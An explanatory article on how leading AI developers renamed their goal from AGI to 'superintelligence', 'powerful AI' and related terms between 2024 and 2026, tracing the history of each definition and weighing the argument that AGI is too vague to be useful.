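# From AGI to superintelligence and powerful AI: how and why AI developers renamed their goal, 2024–2026

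## What AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI meant before 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. For years, OpenAI, DeepMind (now part of Google) and other leading developers said they were trying to build AGI. Between 2024 and 2026, many of these companies' leaders called the term unhelpful and named other goals, such as "powerful AI", "transformative AI" or superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all fields. Observers disagree about why. Some believe the leaders' explanation that the term is too vague, and some think AGI is close or has already been reached. Others see the change as marketing, or as a way to avoid promises that companies had tied to AGI.

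Superintelligence and transformative AI, two of the newer names for the goal, both had published definitions long before 2024. Those definitions use different criteria from each other and from definitions of AGI.

### Where AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology while he was a graduate student at the University of Maryland. He argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the military balance between great powers. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. It did not matter to him whether such systems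 were conscious. His examples of their uses included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle.

Gubrud also argued that a machine that reasoned as well as a person would not tire, and that its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote.

Few people noticed the paper, and the term in use today comes from a second, independent coinage. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this was too controversial and emailed friends for something better. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he explained that the title was controversial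 because narrow AI, which handles one sort of task, is real AI too. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors had also considered "strong AI", a term favoured by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a poor description of the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

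Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. He kept the term "AGI" because he liked the alternatives less and because it was catching on.

The book's own definition did little to clarify the term. As quoted in Kahn (2026), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, it says that AGI systems have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. Kahn asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count.

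Over the following years the common meaning shrank. Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, describes an early standard that took in anything a human can do, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field retreated to tasks a person can do at a computer, and later to the economically valuable ones among them. (The article puts the birth of the term in the mid-20th century, some decades too early, but Gubrud's mines and airplanes do fit the broad starting point.)

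The most consequential definition came from a company, OpenAI. Its Charter of April 2018 stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes tools that need a human operator and systems that only match human performance, but a system need not outperform humans at every kind of economically valuable work to qualify. The definition sets no requirements for understanding, learning or cost.

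OpenAI did not keep to this wording either. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post OpenAI wrote after releasing ChatGPT, repeats the mission sentence almost unchanged but describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The company's about page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also used that version. A system could satisfy one wording and not the other. For example, an adviser that never acts without instructions might be generally smarter than humans, but it would not be highly autonomous.

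### Superintelligence and transformative AI

The idea of a machine well beyond human level is three decades older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". People in the field still argue about this. If Good was right, AGI is a short stage on the way to far more capable machines. Gubrud repeated a version of the argument in 1997.

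In December of that year the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), then at the London School of Economics, defined the modern term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open whether it would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, and he treated the time from human-level AI to superintelligence as a separate question. His later book *Superintelligence* has a slightly looser definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which makes the comparison with humans in general instead of the best human brains.

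Transformative AI started as a grant-maker's term. Holden Karnofsky was deciding how Open Philanthropy, a funder that looked for causes with very large stakes, should treat AI, and he wanted a category built around impact. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a change in society at least as great as the one that farming or industry once brought. Since that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

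- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought a system meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Dario Amodei was one of the three technical advisers he had talked to most. In 2024, as head of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei chose "powerful AI" as his own name for the AI he expected.

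Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be more inclusive than AGI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says the older names imply that human-like or sufficiently general systems deserve most of the concern. Those names leave out narrow systems with enormous effects. Transformative AI covered such systems, but the effects still had to be very large. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" it had in mind, because people also use "transformative" for technologies that merely change an industry.

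### Three tests and one machine

Most of these definitions use one of three tests. Some compare the machine's abilities with a person's. The Wikipedia definition of AGI that Karnofsky quoted in 2016, for example, describes a machine that "could successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses the same kind of comparison but sets a much higher bar. The test in OpenAI's Charter is economic output, and the test in Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is the effect on the world.

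These categories overlap slightly. Karnofsky's detailed definition includes a test of jobs and wages, and Gubrud's combines a comparison with the brain and a test of usefulness to industry. Some research definitions fit none of the categories. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes two, neither of which became a company's mission. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter treated intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, with no comparison to humans. In 2019, François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because developers can raise raw performance with enough data.

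Suppose a company builds a system that can be connected to suitable machinery and left to work on its own for months. It does better work than people in most paid occupations, from bookkeeping and programming to driving and warehouse work. But it learns slowly, needing weeks of retraining to pick up a new card game that a ten-year-old learns in an afternoon. Hardly anyone uses it, because an hour of its work costs twenty times the wage of the person it would replace.

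This system is AGI under the Charter's definition, because it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and the definition has no cost limit. It does not meet the Wikipedia definition, because it cannot do an intellectual task that a child can. It is also not transformative AI, since offices and factories run as they did before and Karnofsky's detailed definition requires costs in the same range as human wages.

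Then computing gets cheaper, until the system costs the same as a human worker. It is no cleverer and still bad at card games, but it now meets Karnofsky's detailed definition. It meets his rough one only if employers adopt it and this transforms the economy, which also depends on laws, unions and customers. It is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense at either price. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether the system is AGI.

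Karnofsky gave an example of AI that could be transformative without being AGI. AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but be useless for most other work.

### What depended on AGI by 2023

These disagreements mattered by 2023 because companies had put AGI into documents that governed a great deal of money. According to Kahn, DeepMind was the first to make AGI a business goal, and Legg put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan when he founded the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. OpenAI's mission referred to AGI, and OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead.

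Investment contracts also used the term AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the lab's preferred partner for commercialising its models, up to but not including AGI. In 2023 it agreed to invest a further $10 billion. In March of that year, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Kahn reports that critics called the paper hype, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "still flawed, still limited".

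### OpenAI's superintelligence of 2023

AI developers were already discussing superintelligence alongside AGI before 2024. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and described the transition to a world with superintelligence as perhaps the most important project in human history.

On 22 May 2023 Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on the subject, *Governance of superintelligence*. They described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They asked the leading developers to coordinate, possibly by agreeing on a yearly limit to the growth of capabilities. They also wanted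 an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit any effort above a certain threshold. Finally, they called for research into making a superintelligence safe, which they described as an open problem.

Six weeks later, on 5 July, OpenAI announced a team for that research in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead it, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to solve the core technical problem. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it wrote "superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level", and that it preferred to aim at the harder target because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop. The Center for AI Safety explained the contrast to lay readers in its newsletter, *AISN #14*, by describing AGI in terms of breadth, as the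 ability to do well on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

People also used "powerful AI", but as an ordinary phrase that nobody had defined. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity". He submitted this statement in the same month that OpenAI published its Charter, which gives the same mission but uses the term "artificial general intelligence".

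In 2023, OpenAI already used the vocabulary of the later years, but in a different way. Its mission named AGI, and superintelligence was the stage after that. The two posts treat superintelligence mostly as something for governments to inspect and for researchers to learn to control. The distinction was not absolute. The May post includes a passage on why OpenAI was building this technology at all, and The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* already described superintelligence as the company's real goal, though this was a journalist's interpretation of where AGI led. Later, developers' own leaders began to use such terms for the goal itself.

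## Which developers changed their words, and which did not

From June 2024 onwards, AI developers changed the name of their goal in three ways. OpenAI and a new company, Safe Superintelligence, named superintelligence as a target beyond AGI. Meta and Microsoft also adopted the word "superintelligence", but put an adjective in front of it. Anthropic's chief executive replaced the term AGI with a description of the system he had in mind. Google DeepMind kept using AGI, and OpenAI kept the term in its mission.

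### A higher target: Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI

On 19 June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, announced a company he had founded with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that they called it Safe Superintelligence (SSI) because that was what they meant to build. "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap," they wrote in their opening statement, promising "one goal and one product" and no distraction from product cycles.

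In 2023, OpenAI treated superintelligence as the stage after AGI and had one research team working on it. Sutskever and his co-founders made it their company's only product. Their statement does not mention AGI or define superintelligence, though they wrote that superintelligence was "within reach".

Sutskever's company is new and has no earlier wording to compare, so the change is in his own vocabulary. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he used to lead fellow researchers at OpenAI in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!"

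Half a year later, Sam Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He and his co-founders had discussed superintelligence in 2023 mostly as something to inspect and control, but he now wrote that OpenAI was "here for the glorious future" and that superintelligent tools could massively speed up scientific discovery.

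This was an addition, since Altman kept AGI as the name of the nearer target. In the same post, he gave OpenAI's mission in its usual wording, which includes AGI.

Five weeks later Altman published *Three Observations*, which discusses AGI throughout. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered another definition, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a lower bar than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires a system to outperform people. Because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached legal consequences to AGI, he added a footnote saying that he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions that governed the companies' relationship. He thought the footnote "silly" but expected some journalists to write something silly without it.

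By June 2025 Altman had changed his wording again. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". He mentioned AGI only once, when noting how strange it would have sounded in 2020 to predict "something close to AGI by 2025".

In July 2025, the technology writer M.G. Siegler observed in *The Endless Rebranding of AI* that Altman had moved to "superintelligence" as AGI became a point of public tension with Microsoft, and had lately gone back to using "AGI" quite often. Later that summer, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term".

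### OpenAI's mission in 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, nevertheless went on using the term "AGI". His statement *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, uses three terms within a few lines. He warns that a handful of companies might end up "using and controlling superintelligence", gives OpenAI's goal as putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and then repeats the mission sentence, which names AGI.

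Journalists who compared this text with the 2018 Charter saw a retreat from AGI. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) has "Less AGI" in its headline, and Euronews (2026) reported that AGI, once the company's focus, was now only one part of its wider AI rollout. (Euronews also expanded the abbreviation as "artificial general superintelligence", which merges the two terms.) OpenAI had changed its emphasis but kept the same mission. The Charter is a set of commitments about AGI, while most of the 2026 principles concern AI in general, including who controls it, who can afford it and how society copes with it.

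Other OpenAI documents from that summer follow the same pattern. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published on 3 June opens with the AGI mission, but uses "frontier AI" and "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" when describing the safety rules that OpenAI wants from legislators. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), updated on 9 June, begins "As we move toward superintelligence". That month Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published a plan for sharing the technology's benefits. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* shows that they built their argument around AGI. At the start of September, OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* still led with the AGI mission.

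There is a rough division of labour in this. OpenAI tends to use "AGI" when it is stating its purpose and promising to share the benefits, and "superintelligence" when it is describing where the technology is heading. The division is loose, and word counts for the four texts by Altman show no steady move from one term to the other:

| Text | Uses of "AGI" | Uses of "superintelligence" or "superintelligent" |
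|---|---|---|
| *Reflections*, January 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | more than 10 | 0 |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | 1 | 5 |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | 2 | 1 |

Four texts by one man are a small sample, and two of them use both words so rarely that one more sentence would change the result. Still, anyone who read only the June 2025 post would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had dropped the term AGI.

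### Superintelligence with an adjective: Meta and Microsoft

Goldman recalls that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier committed the company to "building full general intelligence". Siegler had the impression that Meta had not cared much about AGI before 2025, but even if that is right, the company had said publicly that it was pursuing AGI.

In June 2025 Meta renamed its AI operation Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) calls this the most notable case of a company rebranding its AI work with the word. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that developing superintelligence was "coming into sight", according to Briefly's *Microsoft forms superintelligence team to rival Meta's, stresses 'humanist' focus*. Gross, then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left to join Meta.

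Within weeks, Zuckerberg was calling the goal "personal superintelligence". In a July interview with The Information, which Siegler quotes at length, he used the phrase repeatedly and presented it as "a different vision than what the others are going for". In Meta's open letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July, he wrote that everyone should have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he claimed, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work". He named nobody and did not use the term AGI, but his description of their aim is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

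Zuckerberg did not always use the adjective "personal" either. The word "superintelligence" occurs twelve times in the body of the letter, and only four of those follow "personal". He writes plain "superintelligence" when he discusses how near the technology is or the safety problems it will raise. The adjective indicates who will direct the machine rather than a different or lesser kind of machine.

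Microsoft's version appeared days after Zuckerberg's. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and had run Microsoft's consumer AI unit since March 2024, told The Wall Street Journal that he wanted AI to solve hard problems in energy, education, medical care and food. He called this "humanist superintelligence" and said he was less interested in "AGI or superintelligence for its own sake".

On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft AI (MAI) had formed the MAI Superintelligence Team to pursue humanist superintelligence. He leads it, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. Simonyan had come to Microsoft with him from Inflection, the start-up Suleyman founded, and other members had worked at Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the announcement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman wrote that "we reject narratives about a race to AGI" and that Microsoft was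 not building "an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence".

Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) still presented Suleyman's team as Microsoft's attempt to catch up in "an expensive and crowded race to build artificial general intelligence". Suleyman himself did not always include the word "humanist". He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence".

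He said "free" because Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and had limited the size of the models it could train. Microsoft is therefore an awkward example of a company renaming its goal. It had developed AI before, but under that agreement it could not have had its own AGI programme to rename, although Goldman and Kahn describe the launch as a rebranding.

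Zuckerberg's "personal" superintelligence concerns who gives the machine its goals, while Suleyman's "humanist" superintelligence is about keeping it within limits that people set. Despite this difference, the two phrases share a noun and a reassuring tone, and in December 2025 The Verge dismissed humanist superintelligence as "essentially Zuckerberg's manifesto in a different font", in an article that Digitpatrox reposted.

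Exame (2025), a Brazilian business magazine, lists Amazon's phrase "useful general intelligence" among the year's replacements for AGI. Amazon replaced only the word "artificial", so its phrase is the closest of the new names to the old one.

### A description instead of a name: Anthropic

Dario Amodei changed terms once and kept the new one. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he preferred "powerful AI" to AGI. Business Insider reported that he wanted a term without AGI's "sci-fi" connotations. It also reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta all said they were working toward AGI, and that none had defined it more specifically than OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans".

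Amodei defined "powerful AI" by listing the properties of the system he meant. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do whatever a person can do remotely with a computer, and could work by itself on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies of it at once. He summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than to a machine that matches an ordinary office worker, so the goal was no more modest under the plainer name.

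Fifteen months later, on 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page companion essay about the dangers (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He wrote that the right place to start was "being precise about what level of AI we are talking about", and then reproduced his definition from 2024. He used the same term, with the same meaning, to discuss both possible cures for diseases and possible threats to civilisation, whereas Altman had alternated between two terms over a similar period.

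His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also distanced herself from the term AGI. In Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), she calls it "such a funny term" and says it was useful many years ago and that AI has already surpassed it by some definitions.

"Powerful AI" is better understood as Amodei's own term than as a company-wide one, because the rest of Anthropic was less consistent in its wording. Goldman wrote in August 2025 that executives at both Anthropic and DeepMind still described themselves as "AGI-pilled". People disagree about what this insider slang means. Some use it for the belief that AGI is imminent, and others only for the belief that AI models will keep improving. Goldman and Kahn add that Anthropic has a team studying how to control a future superintelligence, and OpenAI used the word in the same way in 2023.

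### The developers that kept AGI

Google DeepMind has used the term AGI the longest, starting with its first business plan. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis still used it in 2025, telling reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. That year the company published a post titled *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. In a discussion of what AGI means, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, cites the post alongside OpenAI's Charter, a page by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a news report on Elon Musk's plans for xAI.

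Hassabis's use of the term "AGI" had critics. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) granted that talk of AGI makes people "sit up and listen", but argued for discussing particular types of AI and what each could and could not do. Amodei had done something similar for one type of AI six months earlier.

According to Goldman, Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a mission to build AGI, but his forecasts do not depend on that term or on "superintelligence". In April 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, and his prediction that within five years it would be smarter than every human on earth. People who define AGI as human-level AI would put the first milestone at or slightly past AGI and the second well into superintelligence.

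OpenAI's attachment to the term at one point extended to its sales department, whose head called her team "AGI Sherpas".

The 2025 press accounts of a general retreat from AGI were exaggerated. Goldman declared AGI talk "out" in August of that year, though she noted that the phrase had not vanished. Of the four people she quoted as having cooled on it, only Altman ran a company that trained frontier models, and he was using the term again by the following spring. The others were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had become an investor, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, and David Sacks, the US government's "AI czar".

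Exame wrote in December that large technology companies were progressively abandoning the term AGI. The four new names it cites, from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, are all real. But the article does not mention Google DeepMind, and it counts Altman among those playing down the term without mentioning that OpenAI's mission still contained it. Neither Goldman nor Exame counted how often companies used the word. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025), published between those two articles, reported nearly the opposite, that AGI had become "a rallying cry for leading AI labs" and was guiding their research plans and marketing.

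Several leaders turned against the term "AGI" in interviews and essays, but organisations were slower to change the language in their missions and official posts. This difference helps reconcile these accounts. Meta was unusual in renaming its whole AI operation within weeks.

### Refusing both words

A few developers wanted neither AGI nor superintelligence. In April 2024, before any of the changes above, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, called other technology bosses' fascination with AGI "very religious". Amodei made much the same complaint that October but offered a new name for a very ambitious goal, whereas Mensch also objected to the goal.

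Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, objected to the word "general". In February 2025 he told an audience in Paris that "we don't like the term AGI". He argued that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", so it makes little sense to call a machine general because it resembles us. He said Meta called its goal Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, which the team pronounced like the French word for "friend". Such systems would have to learn from their senses how the physical world works, remember consistently, and plan sequences of actions to reach an objective, requirements that involve no comparison with people. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, transcribes the talk.

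Four months later, LeCun's employer, Meta, named its laboratory after superintelligence. LeCun has since left Meta and started his own company, AMI Labs, which uses the earlier name, AMI.

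## The case that AGI is too vague to be useful

Most of the leaders who turned against the term "AGI" objected that nobody agrees on what it means. They were right, since several incompatible definitions were in use well before 2024. But many useful words, such as "adult", are vague. Critics of "AGI" also have to show that its vagueness causes trouble and that a better definition would not fix the problem.

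### What Altman, Amodei and Nadella objected to

Sam Altman made this argument on CNBC in August 2025, the week OpenAI released GPT-5, when an interviewer asked whether the new model brought AGI closer. According to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super…’*, a repost of CNBC's report, he replied that companies and individuals define AGI differently. He gave one definition as an example, AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", and objected that the nature of work keeps changing. He concluded that the question "doesn't really matter", because people would rely on increasingly capable models for more and more things.

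The point about work is a problem for definitions like the one in OpenAI's Charter. If AGI meant AI that does half of all paid work, a system could qualify one year but do only a third of paid work ten years later, because the people it displaced had found jobs that did not exist before. It would stop being AGI without losing any ability. Referring to the jobs of a fixed year solves this, as Holden Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI does with the jobs of 2016.

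Altman preferred to talk about levels. Newsio quotes a talk from November 2024 in which he said that the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI "became too coarse as we get closer". OpenAI's scale had five levels: chatbots, systems that reason, agents that act for a user, AI that makes inventions, and AI that does the work of a whole organisation. That December, he said that some people's idea of AGI was close to OpenAI's o1 model, which had reached the second level, while others meant true superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"*. In January 2025, he said of the five levels, "You can find people that would call each of those AGI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

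This is his strongest evidence, because a listener learns very little from "we are close to AGI" if informed people use the word for both a reasoning chatbot and a machine that can run a company. Altman added in June 2025, at a conference held by the software company Snowflake, that "the same person often will define it differently" (AI Magazine, 2025). His own definition changed that year. In February he had described AGI as a system that works at human level in many fields. By August his personal definition also required a system to keep learning by itself, which he admitted GPT-5 could not do.

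Dario Amodei objected both to the associations of the term AGI and to the idea behind it. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

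Dario Amodei raised the second objection on Lex Fridman's podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), introducing it as "a pointless semantic point". He asked listeners to imagine everyone in 1995 saying that someday there would be supercomputers, which would sequence the genome. Computers did get faster and did do such things, but there was no single day when people crossed a threshold into a new kind of computation. He saw AI the same way, as "a smooth exponential". He believed in AGI if it meant that AI would gradually do more of what humans do and then surpass them, but he considered it "a meaningless buzzword" if it meant "some discrete or separate thing".

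Thresholds can still be useful when change is gradual. Nothing special happens in the brain on an eighteenth birthday, but election officials still need to know who may vote. Amodei's supercomputer argument is a good reason to doubt that anything sudden happens at AGI, but not to avoid naming a level of ability, and his own forecasts depend on one. His essay predicts what would happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and it describes powerful AI as "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". He also told Fridman that a straight-line extrapolation would bring powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, though he expected some delay.

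Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to how companies use the term. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, in early 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold. Nadella said he would look first for economic growth, which should match that of the Industrial Revolution if AI was going to be comparable. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. Benchmark hacking means getting a good score on a test without improving what the test is supposed to measure. Nadella's preferred benchmark was "the world growing at 10%".

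In François Chollet's ARC-AGI test, a model is shown a few grids of coloured squares, each with its transformed version, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Altman said in January that the test's makers would consider 85% a pass and that OpenAI's new system had scored 87.5%. PYMNTS reported in a headline that the model "Passes AGI Threshold". But the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that "there's nothing about ARC that's general". Chollet put the cost of OpenAI's o3 model at about $30 per puzzle in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Some researchers suspected that models with that much computing power could generate every possible answer and choose the best.

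Nadella's alternative, economic growth, is hard to fake, but it also depends on how fast businesses adopt AI, and on interest rates, wars and everything else that affects an economy. A growth figure would come too late to warn anyone that a dangerous system was about to exist. Nadella was also not very exact about the number, mentioning 10%, 7% and, for rich countries after inflation, 5% within one answer.

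Later in the interview Patel asked whether a system would ever automate all cognitive labour. Nadella answered, as Altman would in August, that such labour is "not a static thing". If an AI agent sorted his email, he said, he would have the new job of reviewing the three drafts that mattered. Patel asked whether AI would automate that job too. Nadella granted that it might, but said that by then "there will be a third thing". Patel countered that horses are still useful on some terrain, but nobody employs millions of them.

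The horse example shows the weak point in the argument about changing work. New tasks protect the human share of work only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. A system that could take up each new task as soon as it appeared would be general in the sense Patel meant. Whether anyone can build one is a factual question that remains meaningful even though jobs change.

### Uneven abilities and a single threshold

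Researchers have a better argument than any of the executives do. A single threshold for AGI relies on a machine's abilities rising more or less together, and they do not. In 2025 Science News noted that models that could answer doctoral-level science questions could fail to count the letter r in "strawberry". An adult who can answer such questions can also count letters, so one test result is a much better guide to a person's other abilities than to a machine's.

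Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make the term less vague in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They reviewed earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, measured against people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, which separates narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly limited set, from general ones, which do a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

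| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online crowd work, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None yet |
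| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A system's general level is the level it reaches on most tasks. The language models of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, so their general level was 1. Morris and colleagues thought general level 2 came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They treated autonomy separately because people partly choose how much freedom to give a system. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI.

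They also pointed out that the order in which a system acquires abilities matters for safety. A system that gained expert knowledge of chemistry before it developed sound ethical judgment could be dangerous while still well short of AGI, and a regulator who waited for AGI would then act too late.

The grid makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people arguing about whether a model is AGI may agree that it is at level 1 and differ only on which level counts as AGI. The grid does not remove the vagueness, because somebody still has to decide which tasks count and find skilled adults to compare the machine with. Morris and colleagues set out principles for such a test and left building it to later work.

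In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues went further, arguing that AGI is a bad goal for the field however carefully anyone grades progress toward it. They describe six traps that come with the goal, three of which follow directly from its vagueness. People who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Scientific standards slip because nobody can say which result would count as failure. Developers put off deciding what a system is for by saying it will be general.

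Their other three traps are about how goals get chosen. Calling AGI a technical matter hides the political choices in it, goals can win support through money or luck instead of merit, and people outside a small circle have no say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more people in setting them.

A hospital with a specific goal, such as missing fewer tumours on scans, can test whether a tool achieves it. If a supplier announces that it has moved closer to AGI, the hospital has nothing to test. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, similarly told Science News that the goal is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to recognise it.

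AGI may still have been a useful goal despite its vagueness. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build general systems, and OpenAI's language models proved useful for thousands of tasks that nobody had specified in advance. A field that pursued only specific goals might not have produced these models. Nick Patience, an analyst who told CNBC that AGI was an unhelpful term, still called it a "fantastic North Star for inspiration".

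Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to steering research by a vast, unspecific goal. Their objection applies to superintelligence at least as strongly as to AGI, so it gives developers little support for replacing one with the other.

### Defining the term instead of dropping it

One response to the complaint that AGI is poorly defined is to define it better. Responding to the GPT-5 launch, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, said AI companies "should be forced to declare how they measure up to globally agreed metrics".

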